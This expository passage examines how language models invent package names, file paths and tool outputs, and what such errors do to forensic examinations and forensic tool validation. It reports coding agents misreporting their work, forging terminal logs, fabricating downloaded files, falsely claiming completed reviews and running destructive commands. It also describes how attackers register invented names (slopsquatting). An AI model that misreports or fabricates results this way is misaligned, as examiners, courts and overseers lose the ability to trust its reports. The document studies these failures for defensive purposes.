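The bound applies to base models, which have only learned to imitate text. Companies train them further before release, partly to make them more truthful, and Kalai and colleagues argue, contrary to a common view, that hallucination is avoidable after this stage. Someone could build a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, and it would escape the bound because it would be badly calibrated. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this, since the model was well calibrated before the further training and less so after it.

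Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining guessing to how the field scores its models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of getting a file path right, answering earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero. A company that uses such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined scored answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, could still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented details.

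They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points, so a model that is exactly 90% sure gains as much as it loses, on average, by answering. The forensic puzzles in DFIR-Metric used the same kind of penalty, with a threshold of two thirds, and GPT-4.1 still answered all 150 of them. This fits the idea that models learn the habit of answering during training and keep it when the scoring rules change. *I-CALM* (2026) leaves the benchmarks unchanged and states the rewards and penalties in the user's prompt, which requires no access to the model's workings.

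The case against scoring is plausible, but the 2025 paper supports it with an argument about incentives and a survey of tests, not an experiment comparing the same model trained under both scoring rules. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), appeared in Nature in May 2026. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, whose own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, reports that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less, especially when reasoning, but had not stopped.

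Under any scoring rule, abstaining when confidence is low cannot prevent errors that a model is confident in. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that wrong answers need not come from random guessing, because models also reproduce common human misconceptions. If many web pages repeat a mistake about a registry key, a model may assign that mistake a probability of 95%, and a rule to abstain below 90% would not stop the model from repeating it.

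The other obvious remedy is to let the model look names up in a database. Kalai and Vempala's theory supports this even if the database contains only the training text, since a model may fail to store some of that text. But when a search finds nothing, the model must still either guess or give no answer, and the usual scoring rewards a guess.

Tests of lookup with software packages gave mixed results. Zheng and colleagues gave three open models the five most relevant entries from a database of 10,000 popular crates. The share of names they classed as invented fell from 21.9% to 20.0% in one model and from 19.3% to 18.3% in another, but rose from 20.1% to 20.4% in the third. Asking the models to check and revise their own answers lowered the share slightly more, by two to three percentage points. Djire and colleagues found that lookup lowered the rate in 18 of 32 combinations of a small model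 and a programming language. In both studies the models could still write names outside the suggestions, whereas *PackMonitor* (2026) restricts a model to listed names as it writes. Neither lookup study tested a large commercial assistant that can search the web several times before it answers.

### Counting invented packages

To install a ready-made package, a programmer types a command with its name, and the computer downloads it from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A program can automatically check many thousands of names against a registry, so researchers have counted invented package names on a larger scale than invented names in any other field.

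*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline for how often models invent package names. The researchers had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 code samples in response to questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and tasks written by a language model. On average, the commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. Altogether, the models invented 205,474 different names, and they often repeated a name when the researchers asked the same question again.

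In April 2026, Churilov put the same questions to five newer models, none of which could look anything up. He collected one answer per question from each model, 199,840 in all.

| Model | Package mentions invented, before correction | Package mentions invented, after correction | Answers with an invented package | Answers declined or without usable code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.62% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
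| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.41% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.89% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.10% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

Models rank differently depending on whether inventions are measured as a share of packages or of answers. GPT-5.4-mini invented the largest share of the packages it mentioned, but it had the smallest share of answers containing an invented package, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions.

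The correction dates from the fourth version of the paper, in November 2026. Earlier versions compared the names with package lists saved in 2025. For the new version, Churilov checked the remaining suspect names against the live registries, using two methods per registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as absent only if none of the four checks found it. If a package existed, he compared its creation date with the time of the model's answer, and a name registered after the answer still counted as invented.

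Every model's rate fell by about a fifth, mainly because the earlier versions had counted real packages as invented. Claude Haiku 4.5's total fell from 1,394 invented mentions to 1,098. Of the 296 that Churilov removed, 189 were import names, which can differ from the name a Python package has in the registry. For example, a programmer installs `opencv-python` but writes `import cv2`, so a check that expects the two names to match will report correct code as an invention. Another 51 mentions were of packages that already existed at the time of the answer, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. Eleven remained unclear, and one was a spelling variant of a real package.

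A forensic count could go wrong in the same way with `CurrentControlSet` paths, which are correct but fail in a disk image.

Churilov concludes that the models of 2026 are at the level of the best commercial models of 2024, but he compares his corrected rates with uncorrected ones from 2024. He used the same extraction method as Spracklen and colleagues, so the 2024 rates probably also count some real packages as invented and would be lower if corrected the same way. Before the correction, his five models ranged from 4.62% to 6.10%, close to the 2024 commercial average of 5.2%, so commercial models may have hardly improved on these questions in two years. The open model in his test had a rate of 4.80%, far below the 21.7% average for open models in 2024, though many of those older models were much smaller.

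Other counts have had similar problems. Djire and colleagues found that some earlier methods counted components that come with a programming language as invented packages, because those components don't appear in any registry. This inflated the rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov checked his own data for this error and found none.

In their study of Rust, Zheng and colleagues report a much higher rate than Churilov's. They classed 22.23% of the crate names from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, as invented, but they say about 45% of these were real components that the model had treated as separate crates. Some of the flagged names may not be the models' errors. The most frequent "invented" name was `thread`, and the researchers' listed rules for spotting crate names would also flag `thread::spawn` in a program that has correctly imported `std::thread`. Other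 frequent names, such as `trefcell` and `thashset`, look like the standard types `RefCell` and `HashSet` with a stray letter attached, perhaps by the program that extracted them. So the true rate of invention is probably well below 22%.

### Names that every model invents

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. (Earlier versions of the paper gave 127, but 26 of the names on that list came only from correct import lines.) These 104 are less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%.

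Guesses about an arbitrary fact should vary, and when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. Five models from four companies would rarely arrive at the same false name if each were guessing independently, so something common to all of them must make these names probable.

Churilov suggests two possible explanations. The companies train on much the same web pages, so if tutorials refer to a package by an informal name, every model may learn that name. Models may also apply a naming convention too broadly. Programmers who use Ember, a framework for building websites, write `@ember/service` in their code, but Ember supplies this module only inside its main package, so they can't install it separately. A model that has seen the name in thousands of programs may put it into an installation command.

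Models may also produce some false names by getting one character wrong. Of the 104 names, 54 differ by one character from the name of a registered package. Churilov does not use a two-character limit because the registries hold so many names (PyPI alone has about 857,000) that 81 of the 104 would then count as near misses. The same caution applies to Zheng and colleagues' finding that 86% of false crate names, excluding the confused components, are within five characters of a real one.

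If assistants make the same errors because they draw on the same web pages, two assistants agreeing on a forensic tool's name is weaker evidence that the tool exists than the word of two people who have each used it. No one has tested whether different models also invent the same forensic tools or paths.

### When someone registers an invented name

An attacker can ask popular models many questions, collect the package names they repeatedly invent, and publish a malicious package under each name. A programmer who later follows a model's advice then installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm for free, and neither registry reviews first uploads. Churilov estimates that collecting names on the scale of his survey costs about $1,160 in model fees.

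Such registrations have been rare so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names. One of these packages carried malware, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, some of which may belong to researchers or defenders trying to keep the names from attackers. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware, so an attacker does not have to wait for a model to invent a new name.

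An accidental release gave some evidence on whether publishing such names attracts attackers. On 30 April 2026, a day after sending his list of shared names to PyPI's security team, Churilov published it by mistake. By November, someone had registered one of the 104 names in the corrected set, compared with 24 of the 2,178 other invented names, or about 1% of each group. The study could reliably have detected only a rise to about 10%, so it may have missed a smaller effect.

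Examiners face this risk when they install forensic software the same way, as many do with Volatility 3, the current version of the memory analysis program. Invented file paths don't carry this risk, because nobody can create them on a laptop that the police have already seized.

### From package names to file paths

Churilov's test conditions suggest that 4% or 5% is too high an estimate of the chance that an assistant invents a registry key. His models answered from memory, while many chat services now search the web, which should help with well-documented tools. He ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning to save money, and he did not switch on extended reasoning for the two Claude models. The newest model he tested dates from March 2026, so his results don't cover models released since.

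Other differences suggest that the rate of invented package names is too low an estimate for file paths. Package names appear in the code that uses them, so models' training text contains a great many correct ones, but few people write down where an obscure phone app keeps its chats. A path also has several parts, and each must be right. If a model got each of six parts right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 6% of its paths would still be wrong.

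The rate also changes with the question. Across Churilov's five models, it was between 2% and 3% for the two sets of questions from Stack Overflow and around 5% for tasks written by a language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented 5.13% of its Python packages and 1.67% of its JavaScript packages. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make the rates too low. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to tests built on Stack Overflow. They use real ChatGPT conversations instead, and found 82,843 that contain code. A comparable collection of forensic examiners' questions would be the right starting point for measuring how often models invent names in forensic work.

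Such a count would still have no complete registry to check against. A search of PyPI can confirm that a package does not exist there, but no single list covers every artefact of every version of every program, so a path missing from all known lists may still be real. Even with complete registries, about a fifth of Churilov's first count was wrong.

The package counts in these studies also leave out cases where a model names a real package for a job it can't do. By the same standard, an assistant that recommended LECmd for reading Prefetch files would have made no error, because LECmd is a real tool, even though it can't read those files.

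## What a wrong name does to an examination

A wrong name does the least damage when it causes a visible failure, because the examiner then knows to look again. The six possible outcomes below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to notice.

| What goes wrong | What the examiner sees |
| --- | --- |
| No tool has that name | An error message or a dead link |
| A real tool does a different job | Orderly output that answers another question |
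| The search goes to a wrong path | No results, as if there were no trace |
| The path is right, but the assistant misdescribes the data | Genuine data that seems to support a false statement |
| A command changes a running system | Often nothing unusual |
| An agent reports output from a tool it never ran | A normal-looking result |

### Failures that cost time

An examiner who types an invented program name usually gets an error such as "command not found". Similarly, *First Steps, Lasting Impact* (2026), a paper on examining different operating systems, warns that Volatility stops with a `FileNotFoundError` when the path to a memory image is wrong.

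In *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, describes the delay such errors cause. He pictures an analyst at 3 a.m. who has lost 20 minutes because an older release of Volatility needs the exact Windows version and the analyst chose the wrong one. That delay hardly matters in a laboratory, but during incident response the attacker may use it to move to the next computer.

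The loss is this small only if the examiner then finds the right tool. An examiner who gives up after three dead links leaves the artefact unexamined, and one who installs whatever is available under the invented name may get an attacker's program.

### Real tools that do something else

An examiner who can't find an invented tool may settle for the closest real one. Anyone who looked for "ShimDBExtractor" on Zimmerman's page in 2023 would probably have picked SDB, which reads Windows's compatibility fixes. But the question was whether a user had run a program, and the tool for that was AppCompatCacheParser. SDB would have worked correctly without showing whether the user had run the program.

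The Volatility plugins `pslist` and `psscan` are easy to confuse. `pslist` follows the list of running programs that Windows keeps, while `psscan` searches the whole memory image for data structured like an entry in that list. Malware can remove itself from the list, and Lee gives an example of a program that only `psscan` shows. If an assistant recommends `pslist` for finding hidden programs, the examiner gets a tidy table that leaves out any program hidden this way.

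GPT-4 made a similar substitution when Scanlon and colleagues tested whether it could write a script to recover PNG pictures from a disk image. The usual technique, file carving, searches the raw bytes for the pattern that begins a picture. GPT-4's script instead searched the file system by file extension. It would find many pictures but miss one that somebody had renamed `notes.txt`.

### When "no trace" means a wrong path

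A wrong path doesn't always produce an error. The folder may exist but be the wrong one, or a script may skip the paths it can't open. An examiner may also use a wrong path as a search filter in a forensic suite, get no hits, and report that the device holds no trace of what they were looking for.

How much an empty result is worth depends on how often the path is wrong. Suppose examiners look for a certain trace in 1,000 cases. The trace is present in half of them, a correct path always reveals it, and a wrong path never does. If 4% of the paths are wrong:

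- In the 500 cases without the trace, every search comes back empty.
- In the 500 cases with the trace, 480 searches find it and 20 come back empty.
- That makes 520 empty results, and the trace exists in 20 of them, or 3.8%.

If 20% of the paths are wrong, 100 of the 600 empty results (16.7%) are false. Both error rates are illustrations, not forensic measurements, though the lower one is close to the rate at which 2026 models invented package names.

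The assumption that the trace is as likely present as absent also matters. If the trace is present with probability p and the path is wrong with probability e, the chance that the trace exists after an empty result is:

pe / (1 − p + pe)

Suppose other evidence already makes the trace 90% likely, perhaps because a colleague saw the employee plug in a USB stick. Even if only 4% of paths are wrong, an empty result still leaves a 26% chance that the trace exists. An empty result therefore deserves the most suspicion when the examiner expected to find the trace.

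It is also optimistic to assume that a search of the correct path always finds the trace. SANS ran a contest for forensic agents from April to June 2026, and a judge who tried the winning agent on a test disk image reported that it identified 119 of 143 artefacts of the attack. It missed the other 24, or about 17%, for reasons that SANS doesn't give. With e at 17% and p at one half, the formula gives a 14% chance that a trace exists despite an empty result. This figure is rough because it is based on one run on one image.

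*Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* acknowledges that its confidence filter, which removes doubtful finds, may also remove valid artefacts that lack context because of deletion or encryption. The paper's accuracy score cannot account for anything the model failed to find.

### Twelve references in one examination

An examination usually relies on many references. If an assistant supplied 12, each with a hypothetical 4% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong reference would be 1 − 0.96¹², or about 39%.

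Errors from one model may well not be independent. If the assistant assumes the wrong version of Windows in its first answer, every path that follows may be wrong too. In the extreme case, all 12 references are right in 96% of examinations and all 12 are wrong in the other 4%. The chance of at least one error is then 4%, compared with 39% if errors were independent, but the average number of errors per examination is the same.

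Several empty results confirm each other much less when a single mistake could have made all the searched paths wrong. Suppose copying files would leave traces in three places, and an examiner searches all three and finds nothing. If copying was as likely as not beforehand, and each path has an independent 4% chance of being wrong, the chance that copying happened falls below one in 15,000. If all three paths depend on one assumption that has a 4% chance of being wrong, the chance is about one in 26, because the second and third searches add no evidence.

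Some evidence from software development suggests that errors cluster. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that agents wrote about their own programming work for *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They found at least one claim that was false or unsupported by the agent's records in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. The reports contained at least 319 such claims, which would have affected about 52% of the reports if scattered at random. Some of the clustering may only reflect length, since longer reports have room for more mistakes.

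### A missed trace can harm either side

In the case of the departing employee, a missed entry under `USBSTOR` would harm the company, because it would seem that nobody had connected a USB stick. But suppose the employee says that someone else controlled his laptop remotely that evening. The examiner asks an assistant where a remote-access program keeps its log, searches an invented path, and finds nothing, so the employee appears to be lying. Yin and colleagues note that the times of digital traces can confirm or refute a suspect's account and test an alibi, so a missing trace can deprive either the prosecution or the defence of support.

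Someone who reads the report later may be unable to detect the error. An examiner would write "I found no trace of remote-access software" after searching either the right folder or an invented one. Even if the report includes the path, a reader has to know that it's wrong. An expert for the other side who repeats the search on a copy of the disk will get the same empty result, which seems to confirm the finding. If the report says that something was found, that expert can open it and dispute the finding.

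### Real data with the wrong meaning

Checking that the path exists and that the report quotes the entry accurately won't reveal whether the assistant has misinterpreted the data. The Shimcache, for example, stores the time each listed program's file was last modified. If an assistant describes this as the time the program last ran, a copying program that its maker finished in March may seem to have last run in March, months before the employee resigned. On Windows 10 the Shimcache can also list programs that nobody ever started, so describing it as a list of programs the user ran could lead to a false accusation.

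Scanlon and colleagues deliberately produced an error of this kind. They took an `authorized_keys` file, which lists the keys that can log in to a Linux account, changed the comment on one key to include the word "hacker", and gave the file to ChatGPT. Comments don't affect access, but ChatGPT flagged the key as suspicious and referred to a username "hacker" that didn't exist. When the researchers later asked what the field meant, ChatGPT correctly explained that it was only a comment, so the earlier error wasn't due to missing knowledge.

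### Commands on a running system

Examiners work on copies in the laboratory, but incident responders often have to type commands on the affected computer. A wrong command there can destroy the evidence they came to collect. On Windows, `wevtutil epl Security copy.evtx` saves a copy of the Security log, while `wevtutil cl Security` empties it. If an assistant gives the second command for the first task, a responder with administrator rights will be able to run it without an error, because it is a real command. Windows then records event 1102, which means that someone cleared the log. A later examiner could easily conclude that the attacker was trying to hide evidence.

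Reasonable security advice can have a similar effect. In another of Scanlon and colleagues' tests, a computer was running a reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker's machine and carries out the commands it receives. Once the researchers pointed to the program, ChatGPT identified it and suggested terminating it, among other steps. Terminating the program stops the attacker but also closes the network connection and releases the program's memory, which may hold the only copy of the attacker's commands. A responder who wants that evidence has to capture the memory first.

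How often an assistant's advice has altered evidence is unknown, though coding agents have run destructive commands on their own.

### Reports of tools that never ran

Agents sometimes misreport what they did. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) documents a case from 30 September 2025 in which a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as a coding agent, to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file. It then said that it had undone the change and that `git diff`, which lists differences between versions of files, showed no changes, but the change was still there. The account comes from the developer's complaint, which doesn't establish whether the agent misreported the command's output or never ran it.

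*Your Agent Lied About Running the Code*, a short post on a programmers' blog site, describes a bug report about the agent OpenClaw. A user asked for a Python script that would read a table and print basic statistics. The computer returned "python: command not found". The agent still reported column names and row counts. It also reported saving the script, but the file did not exist. In a forensic examination, the equivalent would be a table of run times from a Prefetch parser that never started. No such case from a real investigation seems to be public.

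Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 safety failures among complaints about coding tools. In 86, the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, and 53 involved forged evidence such as fake terminal logs. One incident can fall into both groups. Only one complaint concerned an agent that invented paths on the user's computer, specifically to the user's home folder. Perhaps agents rarely do this, or perhaps they usually recover after the error message and users don't complain. Complaints can't show how often any of these failures happen.

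*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) made a simulated tool fail every time and recorded how models responded. With the standard instructions, the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, never gave a false value or a false excuse when the tool returned an error status. When the tool reported success but returned no usable value, the model gave one 8.1% of the time for empty results and 45.3% of the time when a placeholder had replaced the value. This matters for forensic work because a tool that searches the wrong folder often finishes normally with an empty table. The OpenClaw case suggests that even an explicit error message doesn't always prevent invention.

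In case studies from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), some agents that could not obtain a document wrote one, saved it under the requested file name, and used it as if they had downloaded it. In a case folder, such a file could be mistaken for extracted evidence.

An agent can also run its tools properly but stop before it has read every file. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing collections of files containing planted defects. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, and in 52.8% of those incomplete runs it claimed that its review was complete. Agents that made this false claim missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding because simpler ones did not reliably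 produce the behaviour, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work. None of the tasks was forensic, but searching a folder of logs for signs of an intruder is very similar. An agent that skips some of the logs and claims a complete review may report no trace of an intruder when the unread logs contain one.

A finding can be correct even when the examiner had no evidence for it. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), Yun, Kim and colleagues had two models reconstruct what other agents had done in a simulated bank. The models were asked, among other things, which earlier record an agent had cited as its source for a detail such as an account number. The logs gave only labels such as `in-3`, and in one version of the test the researchers withheld the table that links labels to records. In 28 cases the right answer was therefore that the evidence was insufficient. Anthropic's Sonnet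 named a source anyway in 26 of them, and in 22 of those it named the actual source. Checking those 22 answers against the full records would have revealed no mistake and no sign that the model had guessed.

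## How forensic tools are tested and what their error rates mean

Forensic software made mistakes long before AI chat assistants existed. The best-known effort to find them is the Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme (CFTT) at NIST, the US standards institute, which has tested forensic products since 2002. Its reports describe what went wrong in the tests but do not give an overall error rate for the product.

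### From a specification to a report

NIST tests one function at a time, such as copying disks or searching for text, so a large forensic suite may need several tests. NIST's *Methodology Overview* (2017) sets out the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A steering committee from law enforcement picks a function and at least one tool. Vendors can ask for a test, but the committee decides.
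2. Staff from NIST and law enforcement write a specification of what tools for that function should do. For text searching, one requirement is that the tool returns exact matches for the search term.
3. They turn the requirements into test assertions. In a draft plan for text search tools, NIST (2018) defines an assertion as a statement that a tester can check after running a test. Each one leads to at least one test case, which consists of a procedure and an expected result.
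4. NIST publishes the specification for comment, revises it and designs the test environment.
5. For each product, NIST's testers read the documentation, choose the test cases that fit its features and run them.
6. NIST writes a report. The steering committee and the vendor review it, and the Department of Homeland Security publishes it.

The testers know what result to expect because they use test images, which are copies of storage devices with known contents. *AutoDFBench 1.0* (Wickramasekara, Mihiranga and colleagues, 2025) describes the images for text searching. Each line containing a search word such as "DireWolf" also has its own four-digit number. In the simplest test, a tool should return the lines numbered 0896, 0898 and 0900. Leaving out any of these is a miss, and returning any other line is a false hit. Harder tests involve Cyrillic or right-to-left scripts, deleted files, and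 files whose pieces lie in different parts of the disk. Cherif and colleagues used this test suite for the disk searches in DFIR-Metric.

The tests for Windows registry tools include keys nested 512 levels deep, damaged registry files, and files manipulated to hide a key.

NIST also wrote the main review of the science behind the field, *Digital Investigation Techniques* (Lyle, Guttman and colleagues, 2022). It explains that CFTT bases each specification on what existing tools do, because no formal standard defines what they must do. If no vendor's product reads a certain app, that gap will not count as a failure in any report.

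Laboratories can run some of the tests themselves through NIST's Federated Testing Project. An examiner starts a computer from a flash drive containing NIST's software, chooses the type of tool to test, follows the instructions for each test case and gets a report in a standard format. The laboratory can send the report and log files to NIST, which checks them before sharing the results.

### Mostly small anomalies

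A CFTT report opens with a summary of the anomalies the testers saw. According to NIST's template for these reports, *Test Results for Mobile Device Acquisition Tool*, most readers need only this summary to judge whether a tool suits their purpose.

The summary needs careful reading, as a report on the commercial suite Belkasoft X illustrates. NIST tested how version 1.11 recovers data from SQLite databases, the format in which many phone apps store their messages. The vendor, Belkasoft, quotes the finding that "All test cases were successful" and then lists the exceptions:

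- The program's database viewer does not show the page size, the journal mode, the number of pages or the text encoding, which are technical settings of the database.
- The program does not label recovered records as deleted or modified.
- It does not give the data type of individual items in a record, such as number or text.

One of NIST's four core tests for SQLite tools checks exactly the four settings that Belkasoft's viewer left out, so a "successful" tool may still lack something in the specification. The missing labels matter more in a real case, where lawyers may be arguing about which chat messages the user deleted. An examiner looking at the recovered messages could not tell this from the labels.

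Test reports also go out of date. NIST's *Mobile Devices* lists an August 2025 report on how version 2.7 of Belkasoft's tool extracts data from phones, and results for version 1.11 may not apply to version 2.7. The page lists 14 reports from 2025 on such tools and two from 2024. NIST also takes time to add apps to its tests. It added WhatsApp in 2019 and TikTok in 2022, and planned to add Signal and Telegram in 2025.

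Lyle and colleagues looked at more than 250 widely used tools and found that most did their job with only minor anomalies. For example, when EnCase 4.22a copied part of a disk in the NTFS format, it got seven sectors (blocks of 512 bytes) wrong and left out one. Another program, FTK Imager, left out all eight. Windows does not keep users' files in those sectors, so probably no evidence was lost.

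The worst failure they describe was in SafeBack 2.0 in 2003. In one configuration, it copied only 2,097,270 of a disk's 17,921,835 sectors, or about 12%, but reported that the copy had succeeded. The vendor fixed the fault within two days of hearing about it. Counting anomalies would not show how much worse this was than the errors in EnCase.

The reassuring result for 250 tools is also based on uneven coverage. The review cites 47 NIST reports on write blockers and 62 on tools for mobile devices, but only two on tools for the Windows registry. According to a notice on NIST's page *MS Windows Registry Tools* (2018), the institute no longer updates the page.

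### Why a single rate misleads

Lyle and colleagues attribute the lack of error rates to the difference between random and systematic errors. They consider digital forensics far more prone to systematic errors than to random ones. Random errors arise because nobody can measure natural processes perfectly, so two measurements of the same sample differ slightly. A systematic error happens every time the same conditions occur. A program can be right most of the time but wrong whenever it meets some obscure condition that its users usually don't know about.

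Suppose a program reads browser histories correctly, except that it gets the time of every visit wrong for one new version of the browser. A tester tries it on 1,000 history files, ten of them from the new version, and finds an error rate of 1%. But on any one laptop, the error rate is 100% if the browser is the new version and zero if it isn't. As people update to the new version, the average error rate across all cases climbs towards 100%, even though the program hasn't changed.

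More testing would help more if errors were random. In that case, 300 independent tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate was below about 1%, because a program with a 1% error rate would have only a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰). But 300 tests on the older browser versions would provide no evidence about the new one. Testers can't cover every version either. Lyle and colleagues conclude that it isn't feasible to test all combinations of tools, computers and sources of evidence.

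Even when a method has a known error rate, its results also depend on the program that carries it out. The chance that two different files have the same SHA-256 hash is practically zero, but a bug in the software that computes the hash might never appear with some files and appear almost every time with others.

A single rate would also combine errors with very different consequences. Lyle and colleagues distinguish these types:

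| Type of error | What could happen |
| --- | --- |
| Incompleteness | A search misses a file that contains the search word |
| Inaccuracy: existence | The tool reports a message that was never on the phone |
| Inaccuracy: alteration | The tool replaces a file's date with today's date |
| Inaccuracy: association | The tool attaches a visit count to the wrong web page |
| Inaccuracy: corruption | The tool fails to allow for missing or damaged data |
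| Misinterpretation | The examiner misunderstands what a value means |

A false positive is something the tool reports that isn't there, and an omission is something that is there but the tool fails to report. Designers often have to accept more of one to get less of the other. A program that recovers deleted pictures will find more of them if it accepts any data that looks roughly like a picture, but it will also produce more false positives. Examiners can recognise those by opening the files, but they can't inspect a picture the program never found.

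Wickramasekara and colleagues think the field should have scores anyway, because NIST's descriptive results make it hard to compare tools. AutoDFBench calculates a tool's precision, which is the share of its reported items that are correct, and its recall, which is the share of the real items that it found. It combines the two into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

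Suppose a disk contains 100 relevant messages. One tool finds 82 and reports nothing false. Another finds all 100 but also reports 22 that don't exist. Both have an F1 score of 0.90, but the first could miss a message that clears a suspect, and the second could report a false one that incriminates him. AutoDFBench also reports precision and recall, which are more useful than the combined score.

A score also depends on the answer key. NIST publishes its registry test files without a list of their contents, so the researchers made one with regipy, a free program that reads registry files. Regipy scored perfectly because it was compared with its own output. A second free program, python-registry, scored about 0.95 in several tests, but 0.61 in one with damaged files and 0.0036 in one with manipulated files. The researchers take these results as support for their answer key. That seems too generous,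 since at 0.0036 the two programs agreed on almost nothing, and the comparison can't show which was wrong.

A test's definition of success can matter just as much. For recovered pictures, AutoDFBench accepts a file if it opens and at least 20% of its bytes match the original. A tool with a perfect score may therefore have recovered badly damaged pictures.

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidance for examiners, recommends explaining reliability through an error mitigation analysis. In this analysis, the laboratory sets out how a technique could fail, what it has done to prevent or detect each failure, and which limitations remain. For example, a disk copy may be incomplete, which the laboratory can detect by comparing the hashes of the disk and the copy. That comparison would have exposed SafeBack's failure even though the program reported success. Lyle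 and colleagues also favour error mitigation analysis, and the standards organisation ASTM International has published a guide to it, E3016.

One purpose of the guide is to answer courts, because the US criteria for judging scientific testimony include a technique's error rate. NIST's slides about E3016, *Confidence in Digital Forensic Results* (2021), add that the word "error" causes confusion, because statisticians use it for a measure of uncertainty while most other people use it for a blunder.

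An error mitigation analysis is weak if a laboratory lists sensible precautions without measuring how well they work. It would help to report rates for stated conditions, such as the share of deleted messages a tool recovers from one app on one version of a phone's operating system. These rates would reflect only what the testers measured, but somebody would have to repeat the work with every major update.

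### What a laboratory has to show

Validation means testing a tool or method on data with known contents to check that it does what examiners use it for. Software engineers use the word more narrowly, to mean checking that a design suits its purpose, and they use "verification" for checking that the finished program follows the design. Lyle and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tower that leans because its plans did not allow for soft ground, even though the builders followed them exactly. NIST avoids both words and calls its work "tool testing".

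ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories, covers the whole method, including the tool, its settings and the examiner's procedure. Under the 2017 edition, a laboratory must validate methods it developed itself and standard methods it has modified or uses outside their intended scope. It must record the requirements, the validation procedure, the results and a statement that the method is fit for its intended use. It must validate the method again after any change that affects the original validation. An outside body checks compliance before accrediting the laboratory.

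The Forensic Science Regulator is a public official who sets quality standards for criminal cases in England and Wales. In guidance on digital methods, the Regulator explains that validation involves showing that a method is fit for its specific intended purpose and that the laboratory understands and explains the method's limitations. A 2021 act of Parliament requires the Regulator to publish a code of practice. The current code is version 2 of *Forensic science activities* (2025), in force since 2 October 2025.

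To test its method, a laboratory that reports on browser histories, for example, first writes down what investigators and courts need, such as the correct page, time and number of visits. It then considers how the method could go wrong and decides in advance which results it will accept. Next it creates a browser history by visiting known pages a known number of times, runs the method on it and compares the results with the criteria. The final report states the limitations, such as that the laboratory tested only certain browser versions.

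Validation is slow, and every important update can require more of it. Simon Cullen, lead scientist for digital forensics at FCN, the forensic network of the UK's police forces, called validating computer examinations "a complex and onerous task" because rapid change makes regular revalidation necessary. FCN has published a template to save laboratories time in planning this validation.

Lyle and colleagues would let laboratories share more of this work. They argue that one organisation can test a tool version in general for everyone, as long as each laboratory understands what the tool can and can't do. They also warn that slight differences between laboratories' computers may change the tool's output, so laboratories that share results still need to do some local checks.

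### Eighty-four visits that were one

In 2011, a Florida jury acquitted Casey Anthony of murdering her two-year-old daughter. At trial, the prosecution claimed she had searched for "chloroform" 84 times on her computer. The number came from CacheBack, a program for reading browser histories. Its designer, John Bradley, testified for the prosecution.

According to the ABA Journal's *Expert*, which drew on a New York Times report, the correct number of visits in the history was one, to a page on sci-spot.com about the use of chloroform in the 1800s.

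A second program, which The Christian Post identifies as NetAnalysis, exposed the mistake. The sheriff's office had also used this program, and it found only one search. The police had that result in 2008, about three years before the trial. Bradley learned of it after testifying and then redesigned CacheBack. He said he told the prosecutor and the sheriff's police about the mistake, but the jurors never heard about it. WBUR's *Why Flawed Evidence Makes It To Trial* (2011) also reports that the prosecution never retracted the figure.

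Lyle and colleagues illustrate such a miscount with a hypothetical browser history. A user searches once for "how to murder your wife", and the next entry, "history of Rome", has a count of 75. A faulty tool attaches the 75 to the murder search. They classify this as an association error because the search and the number are both in the file.

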